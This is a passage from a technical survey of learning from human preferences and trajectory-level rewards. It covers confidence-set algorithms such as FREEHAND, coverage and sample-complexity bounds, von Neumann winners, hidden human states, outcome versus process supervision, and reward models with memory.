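FREEHAND first finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, the candidate reward under which the observed answers are most probable. If 73 of 100 people prefer trajectory A to trajectory B, this estimate gives A a reward about 1 higher than B's.

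Other rewards fit the answers almost as well, so the algorithm collects every candidate whose log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of all the answers) is within a margin ζ of the maximum. With ζ = 2 and the 100 answers, the set contains every reward that puts A between 0.56 and 1.46 above B. The answers do not restrict the reward of a trajectory C that nobody has compared with another trajectory.

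The final line judges each history-dependent policy by the least favourable reward in this confidence set ℛ:

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r in ℛ of ( E_π[r(τ)] − E_ref[r(τ)] )

The second term is the average reward of some reference distribution over trajectories. The algorithm subtracts it because comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. Suppose only two candidates remain, and the reference is always B:

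| Trajectory | First reward | Second reward | First, relative to B | Second, relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 6 | +3 | −2 |

Without the reference term, the worst case would be 1 for A and 3 for C, because the first reward is lower than the second for every trajectory. The algorithm would choose C, even though the second reward fits the data equally well and ranks C last. With the reference term, the worst case relative to B is +1 for A and −2 for C, so the algorithm chooses A.

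Zhan and colleagues recommend that the reference be one of the two distributions that produced the data. The result is then at least as good as the behaviour in the data, if the true reward is in ℛ. This is because the reference behaviour scores 0 under every reward, so the best worst-case score cannot be negative.

### How much the data must cover

The main theorem compares the learned policy with any target policy, such as the optimal one. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of the target by at most about

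C · κ · √(log(𝒩/δ) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons, 𝒩 measures the size of the class of rewards, and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

The factor κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of Φ over the possible reward differences. It is large when some trajectories are far better than others, because people then almost always prefer the better one. If Φ is the logistic function, they prefer it 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 5 and 99.8% when they differ by 6, so it takes many answers to tell the two differences apart. κ² is about 26 if rewards range from 0 to 1, and about 485 million if they range from 0 to 10. Zhan and colleagues can reduce this factor by having people compare single actions, but that part of their theory assumes an additive reward.

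The coverage coefficient C measures how wrong a candidate can be about the target policy while still looking right on the data. Let e(τ) be the true reward minus the candidate reward. Then C is the largest value, over all candidates, of

( E_target[e(τ)] − E_ref[e(τ)] ) / √( E_data[ (e(τ_0) − e(τ_1))² ] )

or 0 if that is negative. Suppose the data consist of random 20-bit strings, the reference is random too, and the target policy always plays 1. If the designer allows only additive rewards, C² is at most 10. If any trajectory-wise reward is possible, C² is about 524,000, because a candidate may be wrong only about the string of twenty 1s, which almost never appears in the data. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to C².

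In ordinary offline learning, where the agent sees a reward at every step, the data usually need only cover the target's state-action pairs one step at a time. The random strings provide this coverage, since each bit is 1 half the time. Zhan and colleagues proved that such coverage is not enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, even if the reward is additive. For example, suppose the data contain only comparisons between 01 and 10. One possible reward gives 1 for every 1 in the string, and another gives 1 for every 0. Under both rewards, 01 and 10 have a total of 1, so each comparison is equally likely to favor either string, and no number of comparisons can show whether 11 or 00 is best. An agent that saw the reward at each step could tell from a single trajectory.

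A second lower bound shows that the guarantee's dependence on trajectory coverage is nearly the best possible. If the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm builds a confidence set for them too, but learning them requires only per-step coverage, a weaker condition, because they are Markovian.

### The planning step

Zhan and colleagues call the last line of FREEHAND "computationally hard in general". Even if only one reward remained in ℛ, the algorithm would still have to plan for a trajectory-wise reward, which is NP-hard because such a reward can encode satisfiability. If ℛ contains several rewards, the algorithm must also find the least favourable one for each policy.

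As a practical substitute, they replace the confidence set with a penalty. A policy and a reward model, usually both neural networks, compete over the quantity

E_π[r(τ)] − E_ref[r(τ)] − β · (log-likelihood of the answers under r)

The policy tries to raise it and the reward model tries to lower it. In each round, the policy takes a step along the score-function gradient, which works for any R(τ). The reward model lowers its reward for the policy's own trajectories, raises it for reference trajectories, and improves its fit to the comparisons. The number β determines how much the fit matters. (The policy gradient printed in the paper lacks the logarithm and uses policies that see only the current state, although the theory calls for the full history.)

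Each of these steps takes little compute, but the sample guarantee applies to the exact solution of the original problem, which the gradient steps are not guaranteed to find. Zhan and colleagues are optimistic because a similar relaxation has succeeded in ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a version of this game that has a sample guarantee. Their reward model is also trained to make the policy score poorly compared with the data, but with a penalty for departing from the maximum-likelihood reward. The penalty is the average amount by which the two rewards differ on the gap in total reward between two trajectories in the data. Their algorithm doesn't construct a confidence set, and it performed about as well as the best existing methods on simulated control tasks. However,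 they assume that the true reward is a sum of step rewards, and their policy updates rely on values for individual states and actions, so the difficulty of planning for a trajectory-wise reward remains.

### Counting episodes and questions

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, conclude that learning from human feedback may not be more difficult than learning from rewards. They support this with a procedure that turns comparisons into rewards for an existing learning algorithm. The procedure fixes one trajectory τ_0 and keeps a set of plausible reward functions. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the procedure checks whether all the plausible functions roughly agree on R(τ) − R(τ_0). If they do, it returns that difference without further comparisons. Otherwise, it has people compare τ with τ_0 many times, converts the share of votes into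 a reward difference, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

Wang and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm that tolerates small reward errors needs no more episodes with this procedure than with true rewards. The number of questions depends on how complex the class of rewards is, not on how many episodes the algorithm runs.

This is consistent with the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues because the agent here can choose its own trajectories. In the example with 01 and 10, the agent could resolve the ambiguity by playing 11 and asking how 11 compares with 10.

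The conclusion also depends on leaving out computing time. Wang and colleagues define sample complexity as the number of interactions with the environment and query complexity as the number of calls to human evaluators. Suppose all strings that satisfy a given formula have the same reward, which the agent knows is either 5 or −5, and all others have a reward of 0. An agent with unlimited computing power can find a satisfying string, ask somebody to compare it with an unsatisfying one, and be almost certain of the reward after that one question. It needs very little data, but it has to solve satisfiability to find the string.

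When the reward is trajectory-wise, the procedure needs a learning algorithm that accepts one number per trajectory. The theorem therefore compares learning from human answers with learning from numerical trajectory-wise rewards, for which planning is already hard. It does not show that non-additive rewards are as easy to handle as additive ones. Wang and colleagues state that their method is computationally efficient for tabular problems in which people compare single state-action pairs and the reward is Markovian. For trajectory-wise rewards, they use an algorithm that must find the highest-value policy across all plausible models before each new batch of episodes.

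The number of questions can be enormous too, because it grows with κ². For 20-step trajectories whose rewards can differ by 20, κ² is about 2 × 10^17 under the logistic function. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and conjecture that a better analysis could avoid it.

### Why mistakes are informative

Comparisons reveal how much better one trajectory is than another only if people sometimes choose the worse one. Suppose everybody always prefers trajectory A to B and B to C. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for A, B and C fit these answers, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even chance of A or C is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second, so an agent choosing between that gamble and a guaranteed B should take B in the first case and the gamble in the second. Wang and colleagues use this example to show that the best policy can be impossible to identify,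 however many answers the agent collects. In a deterministic process with a fixed starting state, the ranking of the trajectories would be enough to identify it.

The agent also has to know the function Φ that turns reward differences into probabilities. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 90.3% of the time. Under the logistic function, the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another increasing function explains the same percentages with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C is then slightly worse than B under the first set of rewards and slightly better under the second. (The proof in the paper has these two probabilities the wrong way round, and with the printed values B would be better in both cases.)

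### Preferences without a reward

Some preferences do not fit any reward function. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, a reward R would have to satisfy R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A), which is impossible. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people had cyclic preferences like these.

For such cases they use the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every other policy. In the cycle, it picks A, B and C with equal probability. Against A, it ties when it picks A, wins with probability 1/3 when it picks B and 2/3 when it picks C, which averages to 1/2 if a tie counts as half a win. A von Neumann winner always exists because it is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred trajectory. Wang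 and colleagues point out that the policy whose existence Chen and colleagues assume is a von Neumann winner, so the assumption always holds.

If a reward does exist and the process is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy, but in a random process it may not be. Suppose a safe route always earns 1, while a risky one earns 2 with probability 80% and −10 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the risky route about 58% of the time, so it is the von Neumann winner even though it earns −0.4 on average. A policy wins comparisons by doing better more often, so a rare disaster counts as only one loss, however large it is.

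To find a von Neumann winner, Wang and colleagues let two learning algorithms play against each other, each in its own copy of the environment. If people judge only the final states, such as how clean a kitchen is, each algorithm's reward is Markovian but changes with its opponent's behaviour. In the tabular setting, efficient algorithms for this problem need on the order of S²·A·H³/ε² episodes to come within ε of a winner. If people judge the whole trajectory, the number of episodes is still bounded, but dynamic programming on the original states no longer works. Wang and colleagues also report that Chen and colleagues' earlier algorithm is computationally inefficient in general, even in the tabular setting.

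### Hidden states in the person

A person who reads a long text may become annoyed halfway through and judge the rest more harshly. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models this with an internal state u_h that the agent never sees. This state depends on everything that has happened so far, and the reward r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h) depends on it. The person gives feedback at some or all of the steps. Averaging over the possible internal states gives an expected reward that depends on the history, so it is non-Markovian.

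Kausik and colleagues' simplest example has two states. The process starts in state 1 and moves to either state with probability 1/2 at each step, whatever the agent does. The reward is 1 if the agent plays action 2 until state 2 first appears and action 1 from then on, and 0 otherwise. A policy that remembers whether state 2 has appeared always earns 1. They show that no Markovian policy can earn more than 3/4 on average, even if it uses the step number.

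The loss comes from the third step, where the agent is in state 1 half the time. The right action in that state depends on whether state 2 appeared at the second step. A Markovian policy's choice can't depend on this, so it is wrong in half of these cases and loses 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on average. (The printed proof doesn't account for a Markovian policy's ability to respond to the current state, but the bound holds for episodes of at least three steps.) Further learning doesn't reduce this loss, so the regret of an agent restricted to Markovian policies grows by at least 1/4 per episode. In this case, adding two bits to the state makes the reward Markovian: one records whether state 2 has appeared, and the other whether the agent has already made a mistake.

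An agent could treat every history as a separate state, but it would then have to learn the dynamics for about (S·A)^H states. Because only the reward depends on the history, Kausik and colleagues' algorithm can learn the dynamics from a polynomial amount of data. The amount needed to learn the reward still depends on the class of possible rewards. Their combination lock example is the hidden string problem with A options per step. The combination is easy to find if the lock reliably clicks after each correct choice, but they proved that every algorithm has exponentially large regret if the agent learns only at the end whether the lock opens.

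They also warn against treating a pair of policies as a single agent that is rewarded when people prefer the first trajectory. Such an agent learns to play the best policy first and the worst policy second, so half the trajectories it shows people come from the worst policy. They instead choose both policies from those that could still be optimal.

### Randomising instead of searching

Planning can be hard in this theory even when the true reward is additive. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, describe two obstacles in earlier algorithms for tabular problems. Some algorithms keep a list of all policies that might still be optimal, which can be exponentially long. Some also search for the two policies whose comparison would be most informative, and dynamic programming cannot solve that problem.

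The two-bit strings show why. Let the reward be additive, and let g_1 and g_2 be the gains from playing 1 instead of 0 at steps 1 and 2. Suppose many comparisons of 11 with 00 have revealed the sum g_1 + g_2 but neither gain separately. The agent then knows how 11 compares with 00 but not how either compares with 01 or 10. The most informative strings to play next are therefore 01 and 10, which are the strings that maximise the XOR reward, and no additive reward can express XOR.

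Wu and Sun add random noise to the estimated rewards instead of searching for the most informative policies. The noise is larger where the comparisons leave more uncertainty. In the example, the sum of the gains is known, so noise that raises g_1 by 2 lowers g_2 by about 2 and makes the string 10 look attractive. The opposite noise makes 01 look attractive, so the agent explores both strings. Every noisy reward is still additive, so backward induction can find the best policy for it.

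The agent compares a trajectory from its current policy with one from the previous round's policy. It asks a person only if randomly drawn reward functions disagree by more than a threshold about the difference in reward between the two. Wu and Sun proved that, ignoring factors other than T, regret over T rounds grows like T^(1−β) with about T^(2β) questions, for any β the designer chooses between 0 and 1/2. With β = 1/4 and a million rounds, T^(1−β) is about 32,000 and T^(2β) is about 1,000. No algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in T between regret and questions.

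The algorithm runs in polynomial time for the Bradley–Terry model, which made it the first, even for tabular problems, to combine efficient computation with a guarantee of sublinear worst-case regret. But the factors omitted from the regret bound are very large. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, one term exceeds 10^20, so the bound is useless for any realistic number of episodes. Wu and Sun concede that the dependence on factors other than T may be loose.

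Wu and Sun's second algorithm randomly draws a reward function and dynamics from those plausible given the data, then plays the best policy for that draw. It also works unchanged for trajectory-wise rewards. However, planning with such rewards can be NP-hard, and Wu and Sun write that it is unclear how to plan efficiently even in tabular MDPs.

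## Additive rewards seen only at the end of a trajectory

Planning with a trajectory-wise reward can be NP-hard, but an additive reward avoids this, because backward induction finds the best policy once the agent knows the step rewards. An agent that sees only the total of each episode therefore has the statistical problem of learning the step rewards, or at least enough about them to act well, from as few episodes as possible.

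In the bit-string process with H = 10 and no noise, the agent can determine an additive reward in eleven episodes by playing the all-zero string and the ten strings with a single 1. If the reward can be any function of the string, the agent has to play all 1,024 strings, because the last string's reward can't be inferred from the other 1,023.

With noisy totals, those eleven strings are no longer the best choice. Suppose the agent has 1,100 episodes. If it plays each of the eleven strings 100 times, its estimate of each gain compares two averages of 100 totals. If it plays random strings instead, every episode gives information about all ten bits. After correcting for the other nine bits, each estimate compares two averages of about 550 totals, which makes its variance 5.5 times smaller.

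### Regression on visit counts

Efroni and colleagues extend this idea to any tabular MDP. They assume that the reward r(s, a) does not depend on the step number, so a problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 unknowns. Let d_k(s, a) be the number of times the agent took action a in state s during episode k, and let Y_k be the total it received. Each episode then gives one noisy linear equation. If an episode with three visits to the kitchen and one to the hall earns 7, and an episode with one visit to the kitchen and three to the hall earns 5, the kitchen is worth 2 and the hall 1. With noise, the agent chooses the rewards that fit best:

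r̂ = argmin over r of Σ_k ( Σ_{s,a} d_k(s, a) · r(s, a) − Y_k )² + λ · Σ_{s,a} r(s, a)²

The small penalty λ makes the reward estimate unique even when the episodes so far don't determine every reward. The equations use the actual visits, so an agent with a poor estimate of the dynamics can still estimate the rewards correctly.

Sometimes the step rewards can't be determined from any number of episodes. Suppose every route takes a robot through the kitchen once and then the office once, and the total is always 3. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the office fit, and so do 3 and 0. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of policy, because every policy earns the same total under both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general test, under which ambiguity is acceptable if every reward function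 that fits the data gives the same result in the intended application. The robot's two reward functions fail this test if a new door later lets it bypass the kitchen, because visiting only the office earns 2 under one and 0 under the other. They also fail if the goal is to learn which room earned the points.

### Exploring with totals alone

To choose informative episodes, an agent can add a bonus to each policy's estimated value that grows with the uncertainty about that value. As with the search for the most informative comparison in the previous section, dynamic programming can't maximise this total, because the bonus is not a sum over steps. Efroni and colleagues note that maximisation problems of this type are NP-hard in general.

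They avoid the problem by adding random noise to the estimated rewards and solving the resulting ordinary MDP, as Wu and Sun later did for comparisons. This takes on the order of 74,000 operations per episode with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. If the dynamics are known, the regret bound over K episodes rises from SAH√K to (SA)^(3/2)·H√K, which is about 6 times larger in this example.

Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, use no regression and allow step losses to change arbitrarily between episodes. For each state, step and action, their algorithm estimates the average total loss over episodes in which the agent took that action in that state at that step. These totals include losses from before the action, but under a Markovian policy the action depends on the past only through the current state.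 The earlier losses therefore add the same amount to every action's average and don't affect the comparison between actions.

When the dynamics are known and SA ≥ H², they achieve regret on the order of H²√(SAK) and prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. An agent that sees every step loss can achieve H√(SAK). Seeing only totals therefore multiplies the regret by H, and the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by H², which is 400 for 20 steps. For unknown dynamics, they prove a bound of H³S√(AK). The earlier bound, from *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2021), was larger by a factor of H²S⁵A², or 640 million for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, so the early bounds gave little indication of how much hiding the step losses increases regret.

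### Learning from recorded trajectories

An agent that learns from existing data cannot choose its episodes. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the first guarantee for this setting beyond small tabular problems. Its algorithm uses regression to split each trajectory's total reward into step rewards, then plans backwards, penalizing choices where the data leave the rewards or transitions uncertain. If the dynamics and rewards are linear in d features, the loss compared with the best policy shrinks like dH³/√N for N trajectories of H steps.

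How much the data must cover was less clear. In the previous section's example, random 20-bit strings cover each single step of the policy that always plays 1, but almost never contain its complete trajectory. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that coverage of single steps is enough. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the data do, which is 2 in this example. With totals between 0 and 1, regression on n trajectories estimates the policy's value to within about

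H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted probability of failure.

This is surprising, because one might expect errors in the step rewards that cancel on the recorded trajectories to add up on others. Suppose all the trajectories pass through a junction with two roads in and two roads out. If the estimate for one road in is 5 too high, the estimate for whichever road follows must be 5 too low for the errors to cancel. A Markovian policy chooses the road out regardless of the road in, so the recorded trajectories pair each road in with both roads out. The estimates for both roads out must therefore be 5 too low, and those for both roads in must be 5 too high. The errors then cancel on every combination of roads, including those a new policy would favour.

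The argument requires that a single Markovian policy produced the data. The previous section's comparisons between 01 and 10 do not meet this condition, because a Markovian policy that plays both bits at both steps would also have produced 00 and 11. This is why single-step coverage can be enough here even though it fails in the previous section.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined more exactly how many additional trajectories are needed when only total rewards are observed. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, and each trajectory has one noisy label between 0 and H whose average is the true total. Their algorithm fits the step rewards and the policy's value together, and gives each policy a pessimistic score. It needs on the order of C·H⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy, where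 C is now defined for the best policy. They also prove that some problems require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories even when C is at most 2. When step rewards are observed, the known lower bound is H³/ε². For H = 20 and ε = 1, leaving out constants, the lower bounds are 160,000 trajectories with only total rewards and 8,000 with step rewards.

The hard case has one state per step, two actions and deterministic dynamics, so it is the bit-string process again. The result allows very noisy labels, such as one that is always either 0 or 20 and correct only on average. If the label is instead a sum of step rewards with independent noise, its standard deviation grows like √H rather than H, and regression on random strings needs only about H³/ε² trajectories.

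### When totals hide the reward

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that collect their own data in problems too large for a table in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound on the number of episodes needed is on the order of C_cov·H³/ε² times a term for the complexity of the candidate functions. The coverability C_cov is the smallest value of C that a single data distribution can achieve for all policies at once, and it is at most SA in a tabular problem. The bound is within about a factor of H of a comparable one for step rewards. It assumes that the candidates include the true rewards and optimal values, and that a step of backward induction never leads outside the candidate functions.

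The algorithm has to fit rewards and values jointly. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that first fits the rewards and then explores as if they were correct can get stuck where it learns nothing new. Fitting them jointly is hard to compute in general, though they found a simpler version for deterministic dynamics.

They also found a class of two-step problems with known dynamics in which the rewards depend on d hidden parameters. An agent that sees both step rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d. For example, suppose the agent has to find a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. The first reward rises steadily as the agent's choice gets closer to that direction. The second falls at the same rate until the match is nearly perfect, then falls more slowly. Either reward alone would guide the agent to the target, but their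 sum is flat except very close to it. The agent may therefore have to try many clearly different directions, and the number of these grows exponentially with d. This is consistent with the upper bound because C_cov is exponentially large too.

### If the reward is not additive

Regression on visit counts can fail completely if the true reward is not additive. For the XOR reward and random two-bit strings, the best additive fit gives every string 1/2, so the agent has no reason to prefer 01 to 00, however much data it has. Lancewicki and Mansour's averages fail in the same way, because each bit at each step has an average total of 1/2. Repeating a string can expose the problem, because its total will be the same each time but will differ from the fitted 1/2. Adding the first bit to the state makes the reward additive and restores the guarantees.

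Chatterji and colleagues model one kind of non-additive outcome directly, a pass-or-fail label whose probability is a logistic function of a score. Their first algorithm has regret on the order of √N over N episodes, but they do not know how to compute its policies efficiently. Their second algorithm is efficient if the score is a sum over steps and the agent can explore every direction in feature space. It replaces the single uncertainty bonus for the whole trajectory with a sum of bonuses for each step, which makes approximate dynamic programming possible, but its regret grows like N^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, the regret over a million episodes is 1,000 for the first algorithm and 10,000 for the second.

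Other outcomes cannot be learned efficiently. Ren and Xie consider a label that is 1 only if every step succeeds. On bit strings this is the hidden-string reward, and they prove that offline learning can take a number of trajectories exponential in H, even with C at most 2. For H = 20, an expected loss below 1/8 requires at least 262,144 trajectories. If the data showed which steps succeeded, one trajectory would reveal the whole string. Although this reward is hard to learn from outcomes, it is easy to plan for, because the label is a product of step successes and backward induction can multiply instead of add.

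To separate learnable outcomes from those too hard to learn, Ren and Xie take two candidate reward functions and compute the ratio of their step-by-step difference to the difference in the resulting outcomes, both squared and averaged over the data. For two hidden 20-bit strings that disagree on every bit, and random data, the ratio is 1 if the outcome is the number of correct bits and about 10 million if every bit must be correct. They prove a polynomial guarantee when this ratio and a similar one for backward induction are bounded, the learner knows how step rewards combine, and the combination has a suitable recursion.

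### Grading each step or only the result

Developers training a language model to reason can grade every step (process supervision) or only the final answer (outcome supervision). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that Lightman and colleagues improved performance in mathematics by about 8% by training a verifier on step grades instead of final answers. Jia and colleagues suspect that such gaps come from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

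For additive rewards with good coverage, the case for step grades is modest. If learning from step grades needs H³/ε² trajectories, graders have to judge H steps in each, or H⁴/ε² steps in total. Outcome supervision needs that many judgements in the worst case, so grading steps then reduces the number of trajectories needed but not the number of judgements.

Reasoning in text is less favourable to outcome supervision. The model's state is everything it has written so far, so covering the states means covering whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage disappears in this case. A proof's correctness is also not a sum over its steps, since one wrong step can ruin it. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) calculates that a chain of 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time, is entirely correct only 37% of the time. At that rate, final answers still give some information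 about each step, because a chain that gets a particular step wrong never succeeds, while about 37% of those that get it right do. At 90% per step, only about one chain in 38,000 succeeds, so a grader who sees only results learns almost nothing about the steps.

Checking the work every ten steps would help a great deal, since even if each step has only a 90% chance of being correct, 35% of ten-step segments contain no errors. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best when information about a step fades at the same rate throughout the chain. Sampling more solutions to the same problem is a weak substitute. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth at most about 10 independent samples, no matter how many are drawn.

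Adding up the step grades can also reward the wrong behaviour. The model that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 points out of 100. A model that writes a perfect proof half the time and otherwise gets every step wrong averages 50, although it proves more theorems.

Developers can also derive step rewards from outcomes. They stop the model partway, let it finish the solution many times, and count how often the answer is right. If the success rate is 40% before a step and 70% after it, the step's reward is 0.3. This difference is the step's advantage, or the change in expected outcome. Jia and colleagues proved that using the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

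Using the expected outcome itself as the step reward can make the agent choose a worse action, because it counts later rewards repeatedly. Suppose action A earns nothing now and 0.6 at the next step, while B earns 1 now and nothing later. The expected future rewards at the two steps add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 1 + 0 = 1 for B, so the agent would choose A even though B earns more. Under a policy that picks A or B at random, the advantages are −0.2 for A and 0.2 for B, so an agent rewarded with advantages would choose B.

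## What reward modelling and language-model training do in practice

Developers who train agents on human judgements seldom look for the best policy under a reward that can be an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory. Some assume that the reward is a sum of step rewards, so that ordinary algorithms work. Others give the reward model a memory that they share with the policy. Developers of language models usually score the whole output and improve the policy in small gradient steps. This method requires no assumption about the form of the reward, but training may stop far from the optimum.

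### Adding up the steps

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network r̂ assigns a reward to every step, and the Bradley–Terry model from the first section compares the two clips' total rewards. Training adjusts r̂ to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise r̂. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip.

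The order of the steps in a clip has no effect on the sum of their predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people are indifferent to when things happen, and they suggest a recurrent network for rewards that depend on the whole sequence of observations. The assumption is easier to defend for short clips, because little can depend on the past within two seconds, but a person judging a short clip can't see any longer dependence. For example, someone watching a two-second clip of a robot entering an office can't tell whether it collected the coffee a minute earlier.

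*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) still makes this assumption. It trains a reward model for self-driving cars on judgements about which of two trajectories was more ethical, and it adds up rewards for single steps. If the state does not record that the car has hit somebody, the model cannot give driving on afterwards a lower reward than driving on when the car has hit nobody.

### What people seem to judge

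Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether people really compare sums of rewards. Their alternative is that people compare regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of optimal ones. In a deterministic environment, the regret of a clip is

V*(first state) − (sum of rewards + V*(last state))

where V* is the most the agent can still earn from a state. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because only the scrape has cost anything yet. The second has the lower regret, because the car ends up much safer than it started.

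Participants in the experiment learned to steer a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.62 for the model based on summed rewards and 0.57 for the one based on regret, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. These losses mean that the two models gave the observed answers geometric-average probabilities of 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed rewards, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

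These results count against the assumption that the step scores people add up are rewards. They are not evidence that people's judgements depend on the history, because the regret of a clip is also a sum over steps. Each term is the negative of the optimal policy's advantage for the action taken, which depends only on the current state and action. The true reward in the task was Markovian too.

That mistake can be harmless. If people judge by regret, an additive model with enough data learns advantages instead of rewards, and maximising advantages over a fixed horizon gives the same optimal policy. With 181 or more of the human comparisons, both models nearly always led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model did so more often.

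The additive model can fail badly if episodes differ in length. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparisons between them cannot distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1. An agent that learns the +1 reward will avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues had to collect a second batch of comparisons to help the additive model. Without that batch, the model's policies were worse than moving at random.

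Psychology provides better evidence that history matters. According to the peak-end rule, associated with Daniel Kahneman, people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Suppose one treatment causes pain of 2 and then 8, while another causes 2, 8 and then 4. The second causes more total pain, 14 against 10, but the average of its peak and end is lower, 6 against 8, so a patient who follows the rule prefers the second. A reward model can reproduce this judgement only if it stores the peak.

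Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, use this rule as one motivation for reward models with memory. They leave open whether an agent that plans holidays should exploit the bias by arranging an especially good last day, or correct for it. They argue that the reward model has to include the bias in either case.

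### A memory for the reward model and the policy

In Early and colleagues' model, the reward is r(s, a, h), where h is a hidden state that changes after every step. An LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, learns both the reward and the rule for updating h. In one of their tasks, the agent moves around a square and earns rewards for standing in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key. The environment's state contains only the agent's position, not whether it has the key. In predicting the total reward of a trajectory, a Markovian model had a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for their preferred model with memory. A program generated the labels, so the result shows that the network can recover a history-dependent reward, but not that people's rewards depend on history.

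The policy also needs the memory, as it did for the coffee-delivery robot, because the right direction to move from a point between the key and the treasure depends on whether the agent already has the key. Early and colleagues therefore add the LSTM's two-number hidden state to the state that the policy receives as input. This is state augmentation with a learned memory in place of a hand-written automaton. Agents that received the true reward but no memory did poorly, while agents with the learned memory did nearly as well as those with the true hidden state, and better on two of the five tasks.

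Two of these tasks do not need a real memory, because the reward depends only on the agent's position and the time. A reward that can vary with the step number would therefore be additive. The Markovian model failed on these two tasks because it did not take the step number as an input.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, worked with comparisons made by real people. Their model scores a clip by a weighted sum Σ_t w_t · r̂_t. The reward r̂_t depends on everything up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole clip, so a decisive moment can count for more. They trained agents on the rewards from three models and, for comparison, on the benchmarks' own rewards. The table shows average scores over eight runs:

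| Tasks | Markovian model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Robot arm | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

The transformer more than doubled the Markovian model's score in the mazes but gained less than two points with the robot arm. In walking and hopping, about 86% of its gain came from one of the four datasets, on which the Markovian model's results varied widely between runs. The LSTM also has a memory but gained much less, so memory alone does not explain the improvement. The experiment suggests that a richer model makes better use of human answers, but it does not test whether agents can pursue history-dependent goals, because the benchmarks score agents by Markovian rewards.

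Kim and colleagues train the agent using r̂_t as the reward for step t and drop the weights, which depend on future steps. The agent therefore maximises a different quantity from the one fitted to people's answers. If its policy depends only on the current state, the agent can respond only to the average of r̂_t over the histories that lead to that state.

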